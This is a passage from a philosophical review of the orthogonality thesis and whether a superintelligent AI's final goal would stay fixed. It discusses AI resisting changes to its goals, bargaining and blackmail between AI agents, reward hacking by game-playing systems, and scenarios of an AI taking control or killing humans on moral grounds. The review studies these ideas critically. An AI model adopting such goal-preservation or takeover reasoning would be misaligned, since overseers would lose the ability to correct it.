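Petersen uses the example of Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books a painful operation for one. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will remember the plan. She behaves more like two people in conflict than like one person with odd tastes. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must be able to count on its future selves to cooperate.

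It is often unclear what counts as a program's future self, because a program can copy itself or swap memories with another. Bostrom had suggested tracking such agents by the goals they pass on. Petersen applies the same idea to an agent's past. If the machine sees its copies as continuing its own project, it should see itself as continuing its designers' project, and they presumably wanted paperclips that people could use. Even if the designer was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, the machine would see no sharp line between her goals and those of other people. It would then look for the most coherent way to combine everybody's goals, and Petersen thinks this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

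The early steps are persuasive, but the step back to the designers is much weaker. A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor can understand exactly what they hoped for and still become a painter. The lack of a sharp line doesn't help the argument much either, since noon is very different from midnight even though no sharp line separates day from night.

Petersen also allows for an important exception. If someone defined a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal. He suspects that such a simple goal could not support a real superintelligence, but admits that if it could, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%. His summary of the argument has six steps. If they were independent, each would need about an 82% chance of being right to give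 30% overall, which seems generous for the step about the designers.

It may also be impossible to combine everyone's goals. In *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, Corabi (2017) argues that a superintelligence might adopt goals that conflict so badly that it could not act, though he draws no firm conclusion. Such a machine would be harmless but useless, so its developers would probably keep changing the design until it acted. Its behavior would then depend on how they had resolved the conflict.

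In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to things that matter morally, such as harm and unfairness. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

Much of Railton's evidence comes from young children. By nine months, infants can work out what other people are trying to do. In their second year, they will try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, even without encouragement or reward. By the age of three or four, they resist rules that seem harmful or unfair, even from adults in authority. He thinks children learn all this much as they learn about language and physical objects.

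Railton also argues that trust is part of how people become intelligent. An infant who refused to rely on anyone until they had proved reliable would miss the experiences that teach children whom to trust. Two-year-old children are reportedly about as good as chimpanzees of the same age at solving problems alone, but they can spontaneously join in a shared task and share the reward, which even adult chimpanzees do not do. He adds that psychopaths, whom people often imagine as coldly rational, tend to have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves.

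This is good evidence that cooperation helped humans become intelligent. It is weaker evidence about a machine that could learn from recorded text or simulations, and weaker still about a singleton, which has no equals to cooperate with. Cooperation can also be limited to the members of a group. Railton gives the example of self-driving cars that learn to drive safely by sharing their data, but cars could share everything with one another and still give no weight to the safety of cyclists.

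Railton doesn't think a machine would need human feelings to be moral. It could model what other people want and give their goals weight for their own sake. Almost any agent that deals with people, including a con artist, has a use for the modelling. But Railton's evidence doesn't show that every intelligent mind would also give other people's goals weight for their own sake, and he doesn't claim that it does. On Dung's reading, Railton argues that moral abilities would develop by default, so a superintelligence without them would be possible but unlikely.

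In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, argues from history. He accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks intelligence and goals seldom diverge that far unless something has forced them to. He proposes replacing the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", under which the angle between intelligence and goals is large but less than 90 degrees.

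Aaronson gives no figure for the angle. If we use the statistical rule that the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of the angle between them, an angle of 80 degrees means a correlation of about 0.17. More intelligent minds would then be somewhat morally better on average, with many exceptions. Such a weak tendency might be reassuring in a world of many machines that could restrain one another, but much less so if a single machine took control.

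His main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and so helped bring about the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. He also describes the Second World War as a vast test of the orthogonality thesis. He thinks the scholars who supported the Nazis were mostly mediocre, with a few exceptions such as the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan. In his view, the Allies won partly because their side was more moral and so attracted more thoughtful people.

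The war is a poor test, because the Nazis drove out Jewish scientists regardless of what they believed, and the winning side included Stalin's Soviet Union. The argument from education is better, but education works on people who already have some sympathy for others. Even if it improves them, it may do nothing for a paperclip maximiser.

In 2023 Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. In a later post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he wrote that events had made him more worried and that governments should be more cautious. He still didn't know whether an AI's goals were orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

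The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (2023) builds on Aaronson's argument. A superintelligence would have to discover truths of mathematics and logic, which nobody can see or touch, so according to the essay it should also be able to discover moral truths, including that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. The fact that we can imagine a brilliant machine that never notices this doesn't make one likely, since we can also imagine a brilliant machine that rejects evolution and don't expect one to exist.

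This is a fair reply to anyone who relies only on what we can imagine. But a machine that rejected evolution would make bad predictions about bacteria, so it would have a reason to correct its mistake whatever its goal was. It is hard to see what a paperclip maximiser would get wrong about steel if it never learned that paperclips don't matter.

One commenter compared the possible systems of belief to a spider's web with many centres, each a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning may lead a mind to a nearby centre, the commenter argued, but nothing marks any one centre as the truth. The essay's author replied that reasoning not only makes our existing beliefs more coherent but also lets us grasp new truths.

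The author gives moral realism an 85% chance of being true, then raises this to 92.5% with a wager. If realism is false, the reasoning goes, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. The author gives the wager a 50% chance of being sound, which removes half of the remaining 15%. But a wager can only help us choose which possibility to plan for, and it can't make moral truths more likely to exist or a machine more likely to find them. Yudkowsky used much the same reasoning in the 1990s, when he argued that building a superintelligence was a moral duty. The author concludes that the orthogonality thesis has about a 50% chance of being true, and that AI has about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

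### Understanding morality without caring about it

Dung can accept much of this. Like Bostrom in 2003, he allows that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at ethics. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, so it is consistent with moral reasoning improving along with every other kind of reasoning.

But the machine would still judge any change of goal by its current goal, so Dung expects that a paperclip maximiser would usually keep its goal even after making a correct moral discovery.

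People seem to revise their final goals, but Dung offers two explanations of why a machine might not. Perhaps our real final goals are basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we never revise. Or perhaps people differ from AI systems, whose training may fix their goals by a process separate from their reasoning. The first explanation is not very convincing, because a drive can persist without determining what someone does, as when people on hunger strike still want food but refuse to eat.

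Dung's reply so far assumes that only what serves the machine's existing goals can motivate it. Kantians would reject that assumption, as would internalists, who think that moral judgements motivate by themselves. Dung therefore answers the argument from internalism separately.

He grants the strong version of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. His case would be easier to make on the weaker version that many internalists hold, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, because a superintelligence might be neither.

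He then considers what this version of internalism implies about people who seem to understand morality and not care. A professor of moral philosophy might, for example, give excellent advice and write brilliantly about why cruelty is wrong, but have no inclination to avoid being cruel. Internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but deny that she is making real moral judgements. On one account, she uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean something like "what other people call wrong". Her judgements don't count as moral because they lack the right connection to her motives, not because she lacks intelligence.

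Internalism is likewise compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting". Similarly, bachelors are unmarried by definition, but a bachelor can still get married, and we then stop calling him a bachelor.

A critic could answer that a superintelligence must be able to make real moral judgements, because morality is one of the domains in which it has to surpass us. On that definition, the machine in Dung's example is not a superintelligence. But it could still defeat armies and send probes to other galaxies, so it would be no less dangerous.

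To rescue the argument, a critic would have to claim that working out the moral truth would cause any mind to have a motive strong enough to overcome its other goals. Dung doesn't prove this claim false, but internalism, as he interprets it, doesn't support it. We therefore can't count the 41% of metaethicists who favour internalism as supporters of the claim.

Dung thinks critics would do better to show that a mind cannot learn certain skills unless it has certain final goals. Current AI provides some evidence against such a link. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a rule for scoring a system's behaviour, and training makes the system better at getting a high score. Training works with almost any rule, as long as rewards are not too rare. Some game-playing systems have learned to move endlessly in circles, collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended.

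But a video game is much simpler than the range of real-world tasks that a superintelligence could handle. Dung leaves open whether developers could train such broad ability with an equally wide variety of rewards, and how far his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways, because their final goals are harder to identify.

Railton's work on children raises the possibility that broad intelligence depends on curiosity and a willingness to cooperate. If it does, every superintelligence might have to care about knowledge and other minds. However, a paperclip maximiser could value both as means to more paperclips. A critic would have to show that an agent can learn from them only if it values them for their own sake, and Railton's evidence does not show this.

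### Would true morality be safe for us?

Suppose Häggström's Tall Order is true, and every superintelligence ends up doing what is objectively right. This might still be very bad for people, because we don't know what true morality requires.

*What might superintelligences value?* (2015), an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, argues that the problem could arise even with machines designed to look after us. To care for people reliably, a machine would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have hopes, pleasures and disappointments. Such a machine would be a rational agent, and if Kant was right, its values would converge with those of other rational agents. While trying to understand the universe, it might discover a God or a cosmic purpose to which humans were irrelevant, and reluctantly set us aside.

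The essay concludes that trying to make a superintelligence friendly could leave us worse off than not trying. This conclusion is hard to act on, because a superintelligence that nobody had tried to make friendly might pursue a goal such as making paperclips. A commenter objected that Kant's moral principle is purely formal and does not direct anyone towards a particular end. If the commenter is right, Kant's view gives less reason to expect every superintelligence to adopt the same cosmic purpose.

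In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed a more definite case, a machine that acts on hedonistic utilitarianism. Under this theory, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering, so the machine would turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Häggström explains that human brains are very inefficient by this standard, so the machine would have strong moral reasons to take us apart.

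*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if it would be objectively good for a superintelligence to kill us, then we should be killed, and Dung thinks we probably ought not to resist. Chalmers had distinguished how good a future would be for a person and the people they care about from how good it would be from a neutral standpoint. He thought that replacing all humans with machines would plausibly be bad from the first standpoint but might be good from the second. Even someone who cares only about the neutral standpoint should hesitate to let a machine kill everyone, because a machine that has discovered the moral truth may look exactly like one that has made a mistake in its moral reasoning or one that is lying.

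As a compromise, Bostrom suggested turning almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keeping a small reserve, perhaps the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. By his count, this would leave a hundred billion galaxies devoted to pleasure, so a hedonist would lose only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible value. In the reserve, people would have room to build civilisations that could last for billions of years. The compromise looks very attractive for anyone unsure whether hedonistic utilitarianism is true.

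But a machine that acted strictly on hedonistic utilitarianism would refuse the compromise, because it would not give up all the pleasure that the Milky Way could produce, even if far more were available elsewhere. The compromise is possible only if people can choose the machine's goal when they build it, which means that the Tall Order must be at least partly false. In that case, Häggström points out, people would have to decide for themselves whether to do what is best for humanity or what is best for the universe.

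## 2011 to 2025: whether a final goal would stay fixed

Even if a superintelligence never discovered morality, its goal could still change. Another agent might reward it for adopting a different one, it might damage its own goal while rewriting its software, or it might simply drop the goal. Any of these would matter to Bostrom's argument, because a machine whose goal today is to make paperclips will fill distant galaxies with them only if it still has that goal when its probes arrive.

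### Judging a change by the goal one already has

Yudkowsky restated the case for a fixed goal in 2011, and a year later Bostrom gave the name "goal-content integrity" to the tendency it predicts. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An agent chooses the action that it expects to serve its present final goal best.
2. Changing its final goal is one of the actions open to it.
3. After a change, it would work towards the new goal instead of the old one.
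4. A change would therefore usually leave its present goal less fully achieved.
5. So the agent will usually refuse to change.

Suppose a machine expects to make a billion paperclips a year for a thousand years, or a trillion in all. A conservation group offers it 50 million paperclips if it will rewrite itself to care about wetlands instead. If it accepts, there will be only 50 million paperclips instead of a trillion, because a machine that cares about wetlands has no reason to make more. The machine may correctly predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but that adds no paperclips. Only an offer of more than a trillion would persuade it.

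The argument doesn't cover instrumental goals, so the same machine will switch from steel to aluminium when prices change. Bostrom thought that keeping a final goal would be even more basic for software than survival. A program that can copy itself loses nothing by deleting the original if the copy also has the goal of making paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view, see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some deeper standard, and change its goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that one".

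This answer is consistent, but it makes the claim that goals last partly a matter of definition. A machine that will always want paperclips and one that will eventually find a worthier goal could behave identically for centuries. To predict what either would do with a galaxy, we would have to know which kind we had built, and the fact that true maximisers never change their goals doesn't tell us that.

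### When an agent would change its goal on purpose

Bostrom listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goal. In one, it wants others to trust it. Suppose a paperclip machine needs to borrow steel from a lender who can read its code and see that it would never repay. If the machine makes keeping its promises a final goal and lets the lender check, it gets the steel. In another, other agents may have preferences about what its goal is, and it could change the goal to please or thwart them.

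An agent might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that is moved by compassion. Or storing part of its goal might use more resources than that part is worth. For example, a paperclip machine's utility function might include a long clause about paperclips made from a very rare metal. Storing the clause uses up material for 1,000 paperclips. The clause has a one-in-a-million chance of ever affecting a decision, and if it did, the machine would gain a million paperclips. The expected gain from keeping the clause is one paperclip, so the machine should delete it.

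In all these situations, the agent still judges a change to its goal by the goal it had beforehand. The situations limit how often an agent would refuse such a change, but they don't undermine its usual reason for refusing.

People seem much less attached to their goals. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another individual, or may want the experience of parenthood, which includes the change of heart. He also thinks we often let our values drift because we don't know exactly what they are. These explanations are plausible, but they could explain almost any change of heart after the fact, so human behaviour is a poor test of the argument.

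### The mountain of paperclips

Häggström describes an offer that even a paperclip maximiser would accept. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the maximiser. It can read the maximiser's source code, so the maximiser can't fake a conversion. If the maximiser refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will smash it and then destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise, and the two of them will preserve ecosystems everywhere else. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

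The threat matters more than the number of paperclips offered. At one gram each, 10^17 paperclips weigh 100 billion tonnes, but the iron in the Earth would make roughly 20 billion times as many. A maximiser that expected to get hold of the whole planet would reject the offer if it could do so safely. If refusing would leave it with nothing, it would accept even a single paperclip. It needn't trust its captor much, because a one-in-a-million chance of getting 10^17 paperclips is still worth 100 billion paperclips in expectation.

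Häggström notes that the result depends on how the maximiser makes decisions. It will obey under both classical approaches: causal decision theory, which looks at what an action would bring about, and evidential decision theory, which looks at what the action would be evidence for. The example seems not to work under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach. Roughly, an agent of this type follows whichever decision rule would serve it best, given that others may predict the rule. If its rule is never to give in to blackmail, a blackmailer who can read its code has nothing to gain by threatening it. The captor might still smash it to protect the ecosystems, though, in which case refusing would not have helped it.

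Bostrom also mentions that an agent using evidential decision theory might change its final goal to one that includes kindness to similar agents elsewhere in the universe, because its choice would be evidence that they were doing the same. But it could get the same result by keeping its old goal and always acting as if it had the new one.

### Bargains, enemies and allies

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work through many more deals and threats of this kind in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. In most of them, an agent changes its utility function only if the change looks better by its old utility function, the agent cares how others will treat it, and the others can see at least part of what it wants.

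In one case, two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly rewrites itself to hate getting less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent. If both agents do this, both get nothing.

In another scenario, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies. It publicly rewrites itself so that it can't bear the creation of green paperclips, and its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it. This serves its original goal, which counted paperclips of any colour. The drawback is that the rewritten machine would do its best to stop its enemies from making them.

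In the most worrying case, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks so that each can trust the other. A powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. War would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 1,000 thumbtacks.

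| | Original goal (paperclips only) | Shared goal (half and half) |
|---|---|---|
| War | 100 | 100 |
| Giving in | 0 | 500 |

The allies judge by their shared goal and give in. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it saw each change as an improvement when it made it. So an agent that rejects every change it dislikes can still lose its original goal over a series of changes. The maximiser could have protected itself by adding a rule, when it made the alliance, against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goal. Miller and colleagues add that its partners would trust it less if, while it still had its old goal, it had left itself an easy way to drop the new one.

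Miller and his co-authors present their cases as counterexamples to a "strong" orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal in every environment. They don't dispute the "weak" thesis, which holds only that each such pair is compatible in some environment. Yudkowsky used "strong" and "weak" for a different distinction, and his strong form is about how hard it is to build an agent with a given goal. If rivals pressure a paperclip maximiser into giving up paperclips, that is a counterexample to the strong thesis as Miller defines it, but the maximiser may still have been easy to build.

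Miller and colleagues treat this as a problem for orthogonality because a more intelligent agent understands bargaining better and so has more reason to change its goal. It seems clearer to treat it as a limit on how long a goal lasts, since the agent was highly intelligent and still wanted paperclips until it met its rivals.

How much of an agent's original goal survives depends on how much competition it faces. According to Miller and colleagues, an agent far more powerful than everyone around it doesn't need to change its goal to influence others, and the full orthogonality thesis applies to it. An agent with a few powerful neighbours would probably make some changes. In a crowded universe where falling slightly behind means death, every survivor would have given up almost all of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy. They compare this to perfect competition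 in economics, which drives every firm's profit to zero. The agents could agree to stop changing their goals, but each would be tempted to cheat.

### Totschnig on choosing one's own goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that an AI could be autonomous in Kant's sense, able to give itself the law, and might therefore replace the goal it started with. This is more demanding than the engineering sense, in which a self-driving car is autonomous because it finds its own way to a destination that someone else has chosen. Totschnig doesn't claim that anyone could build an AI with Kant's kind of autonomy today.

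Totschnig considers two objections to the case for a fixed goal, both of which he thinks are inconclusive. The first is that people sometimes change what they live for, so perhaps machines could too. Defenders reply that human minds are the muddled product of evolution and never had a single final goal. The second is that reconsidering one's goals seems to be a mark of intelligence. Defenders reply that this may be a human peculiarity, and that a machine might see consistency where we see obstinacy. Totschnig grants that both replies have some merit.

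Totschnig himself objects that an agent's goal depends on its beliefs, so its understanding of the goal may shift as its picture of the world changes. More importantly, he thinks, a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. On his account, a goal has authority only because it serves some value, and a goal that serves no value is "irrelevant and moot". A general AI would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of the values it recognised. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an agent's own will, but Totschnig expects a general AI to change its original goal on any of these views. He concludes that we needn't fear a paperclip AI but can't hope to control a superhuman one.

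Totschnig's argument is weakest where it assumes that an agent that knows goals need a justification will need one before it acts. A paperclip maximiser could read his paper, agree that nothing justifies its goal, and keep making paperclips, because it has no interest in having a justified goal. He might answer that such a machine would lack general intelligence. But it would still be dangerous if it could plan, invent and build probes, and he gives no reason to think that these abilities require caring whether a goal is valid.

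Another difficulty is that if the machine holds some value for its own sake and picks its goals to serve it, that value is its final goal in Bostrom's sense, and paperclips were only ever a means. Häggström answers Lindenfors in much the same way. Totschnig's best response is that the machine would discover its values for itself instead of getting them from its designers, which leads back to the dispute about whether intelligence brings moral insight.

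Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, gives a computer scientist's reply to Totschnig. She imagines a hierarchy of utility functions, with "maximise paperclips" near the bottom and "serve humanity" above it. When the world has enough paperclips, the higher function replaces the lower one with something more useful. The machine would keep taking up and dropping goals while its highest goal never changed, and Dennis expects that many lay people would call it fully autonomous. The fate of the universe would still depend on that highest goal.

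Dennis nevertheless agrees with Totschnig that real AIs may well change their goals. The claim that a rational agent never does so assumes that the agent can predict the results of its actions perfectly, which would take a model as complex as reality itself. An agent that avoided every action it believed would change its goal could still change it by mistake. An agent with limited time and memory may also use shortcuts, such as accepting the first plan that seems good enough, and some of these could lead it to change its goal deliberately.

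The size of this problem depends on how often mistakes happen. If a machine rewrites itself 1,000 times and each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving them all. If the chance of corruption is one in a billion per rewrite, the goal has a 99.9999% chance of surviving. A machine pursuing a goal has a strong reason to reduce the error rate, perhaps by having many copies check each change, so accidents threaten early, error-prone systems more than mature ones. Accidents are also not especially likely to replace a bad goal with a good one.

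### The timing problem

Totschnig and Dennis doubt that real AIs would be simple goal-maximisers. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept for the sake of argument that a superintelligence is rational only about means and never considers whether its ends are worth having. They argue that it could abandon its goal and still be rational in this sense.

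One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she declines cake from a friend. She missed cake only after she had given up the goal, so they conclude that she never failed to take the means to a goal she had. They claim that an agent that drops its goal makes no mistake about means and ends. They don't predict that AIs will abandon their goals, and they agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

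Some philosophers already understand rationality in a way that allows an agent to drop a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* uses the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that this requires killing a rival. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality requires the ruler to make these attitudes fit together, which the ruler can do by giving up the intention to stay in power instead of killing the rival. Dropping a goal can therefore be coherent, but the view gives the ruler no motive to choose that option over the murder.

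Critics on the forum LessWrong thought that *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* looked for the mistake at the wrong time. One discussed Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The critic argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is knowingly giving up something she needs to get one.

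The paper replies that Marian can't fail to achieve a goal by abandoning it while she still has it, because the failure comes the next day, when the goal is no longer hers. The critic answered that it is instrumentally irrational not to take the necessary means, whether or not a failure follows. This seems right. If Marian threw away her only tin of blue paint on the first day, she would be irrational that day, even though she wouldn't fail to paint the wall until the next. Southan, Ward and Semler accept that throwing away one's means is normally irrational, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If what Marian wants is a blue wall, it is hard to see why the exception should apply, since losing the goal and losing the paint both leave the wall unpainted.

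The exception makes more sense if having a goal means only being disposed to pursue it for as long as one has it. Another critic doubted that anything so detached from desire should be called a goal. Southan agreed that the best way to challenge the argument was to examine what it means to have a goal, and said that timing was no longer really the issue, although the name had stuck.

A numerical example, adapted from one commenter's, illustrates the disagreement. An agent can make either 10 paperclips or 50 cakes in a day. Today it will make 10 paperclips whatever happens, and tonight it can switch its goal to cakes.

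| How the agent ranks the two futures | Keep the goal | Switch to cakes |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on both days | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Paperclips today only | 10 | 10 |
| Each day by whatever goal it has that day | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 50 = 60 |

An agent that counts paperclips on both days will keep its goal. An agent that considers only today has no reason to prefer keeping its goal or changing it. An agent that judges each day by the goal it will have that day should switch, ideally to a goal even easier to achieve than baking. A commenter summarized earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues similarly, saying that an agent resists a change of goal if it evaluates the future by its current goal.

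Southan said the paper's "narrow target" was the idea that instrumental rationality alone would make any superintelligence preserve its goal. A commenter had argued that people will probably build AIs that rank possible futures by the values the AIs hold now, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that the argument needs more assumptions than Bostrom and Omohundro wanted to make, since they meant their claim to cover even a superintelligence unlike anything we know.

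The claim that survives is conditional. If an agent ranks whole futures by its current goal and can foresee what changing that goal would lead to, it will refuse the change unless the change serves the current goal. The argument does not show that every superintelligence must be like this. But an agent that cared only about today would never launch a probe towards another galaxy, and one that could satisfy itself by adopting an easier goal would have much less reason to launch one. The agents most likely to reshape the reachable universe are therefore also the most likely to keep their goals.

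A singleton of this kind would have nobody to impress, bargain with or fear, so most of its reasons to change its goal would disappear once it had taken control. Before then, while it still needed allies and could lose to its rivals, it might have changed its goal several times. The fate of the universe would depend on the goal it had when its last serious rival was gone, which might not be the one its designers gave it.

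## 2021: whether the argument uses two meanings of intelligence

In the case for a fixed goal, the agent is brilliant at finding ways to achieve its goal but never questions the goal itself. In 2021 Müller and Cannon asked whether such an agent could escape human control. They suspected that escaping would require a broader kind of intelligence, and that an agent with that intelligence might stop wanting paperclips.

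### One word in two premises

They accept both premises of the short argument for existential risk, provided that each uses "intelligence" in the sense that makes it true. To keep the senses apart they add subscripts, *g* for general and *i* for instrumental, and the argument then runs roughly like this:

1. Superintelligent(g) AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence(i) can go with any goals.

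Conclusion: superintelligent(g, i) AI poses an existential risk.

Writers usually support the first premise by imagining something like a human mind that is better at everything. Bostrom supports the second by pointing out that a search for good plans can serve any goal. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as "rivers have banks" and "banks lend money" don't imply that rivers have something that lends money.

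A natural reply is that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon find this plausible, but say that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of the mind. An agent's ability to plan might serve any goal, but the agent would also consider whether a goal is worth having, and would reject most goals.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, had made a similar charge. It finds three meanings of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book and rates how plausible four steps of his argument are under each.

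| Step | Ability to do nearly all human cognitive tasks | A single quantity, like IQ | Skill at prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All the skills needed to take control | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd final goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| No change of goals | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

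No column makes all four steps likely. The essay describes the ratings as vague and subjective, and one of them looks too low. An agent that could predict and plan well in every field could predict how people respond to flattery or threats, and could plan to learn whatever else it needed. The definition leaves open whether planning skill ever gets that broad.

### If both premises mean general intelligence

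If "intelligence" means the full human range of abilities in both premises, the orthogonality thesis implies that a mind better than ours at everything, including thinking about ethics, could still care only about making paperclips. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe. They argue that someone whose parents raised them to count grains of sand could think about it one day and stop.

They see four ways to deny that a superintelligence would do the same. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might also reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who expects less of a superintelligence needs a substantial new argument.

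When the paper came out, one of the two philosophers posted a summary on LessWrong and asked readers to look for mistakes. One reader replied that all humans are generally intelligent, but some have spent years trying to exterminate other races while others were proving Fermat's Last Theorem or seeking nirvana. Another imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent. Each might still prefer their own country, because the preference came from their history and not from a mistake in logic.

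These examples show that reflection need not lead people to agree on their goals, though they don't refute the claim that people can revise them. The objection is reassuring only if reflection moves a machine's goals in a direction safe for us. When pressed on this, one of the philosophers said they assumed that the results of reflection would not be random. The reader was unconvinced, since machines might reliably conclude that humans were evil beings who had enslaved them.

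### If both premises mean instrumental intelligence

Both premises might instead concern only skill at reaching given goals. Programs such as AlphaGo and AlphaZero already play board games far better than any person, and they threaten nobody. Müller and Cannon argue that playing even better wouldn't make them a threat, because a program that knows only the board cannot form plans about anything else. Omohundro's chess machine becomes dangerous when it works out that electricity, computers and people affect its chances of winning. It has then widened the "frame" of its problem, meaning the range of things it treats as relevant.

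People often do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier has much the same problem throughout the battle, which is to follow orders and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. In their view, calling both "problem solvers" misses this difference.

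This completes the dilemma. A machine that cannot widen its frame will never act outside the game of Go. If it can, they think any limit on the widening would be arbitrary, including one that lets the machine consider seizing the power grid but not ask whether winning at Go is worth it.

But the general who gives up a battle is still trying to win the war. To question her final goal, she would have to ask whether the war was worth fighting. The adult who lets the child win presumably cared about the child before the game began. In both examples, the wider frame brings in something the agent already wanted, whereas a machine that wanted only to win at Go would search the wider frame for more ways of winning. That gives a reason for the stopping point as far as action is concerned, but it doesn't explain why the machine would be unable to have the other thoughts at all.

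Müller and Cannon press this point with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++" and a list of 14 thoughts. They say that the standard argument assumes it could have the first four:

- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent.
- It cannot win if someone turns it off.
- Dominating the world would help it reach its goals.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances.

It supposedly cannot think the other ten. These include the thoughts that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, that world domination may involve suffering, that promises are worth keeping, and that some things matter more than Go. A mind clever enough to think the first group, they argue, should also be clever enough to think the second.

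### Two repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might save the argument. The first is relativism about goals. If no goal is better than any other, reflection can't reveal a better one, and the orthogonality thesis could hold even for general intelligence. They object that relativists could call human extinction a "risk" only according to their own ethics, and couldn't even discuss the matter with someone who welcomed extinction.

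Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily, despite being highly sceptical of moral realism. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects that kind of realism but is as certain as any realist that we mustn't stomp on babies. Häggström is right that doubting moral realism needn't end ethical discussion. People with different values can still argue about consistency and consequences, and anyone who wants humanity to survive has a reason to worry about a machine that doesn't share that goal.

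The second repair supposes that the AI has moral insight without moral motivation, so it understands that it should pursue a different goal but has no inclination to do so. Müller and Cannon doubt whether such insight is possible. They also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all could exist, and whether it would be dangerous. However, a paperclip maximiser is motivated to make paperclips and lacks only moral motivation.

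Müller and Cannon add that this repair would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. But the claim that a machine could understand morality without being motivated by it is very close to what defenders of the thesis mean, and Dung uses it to answer them.

They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, though they acknowledge that they may have missed one. They also think highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

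### Häggström on the four options

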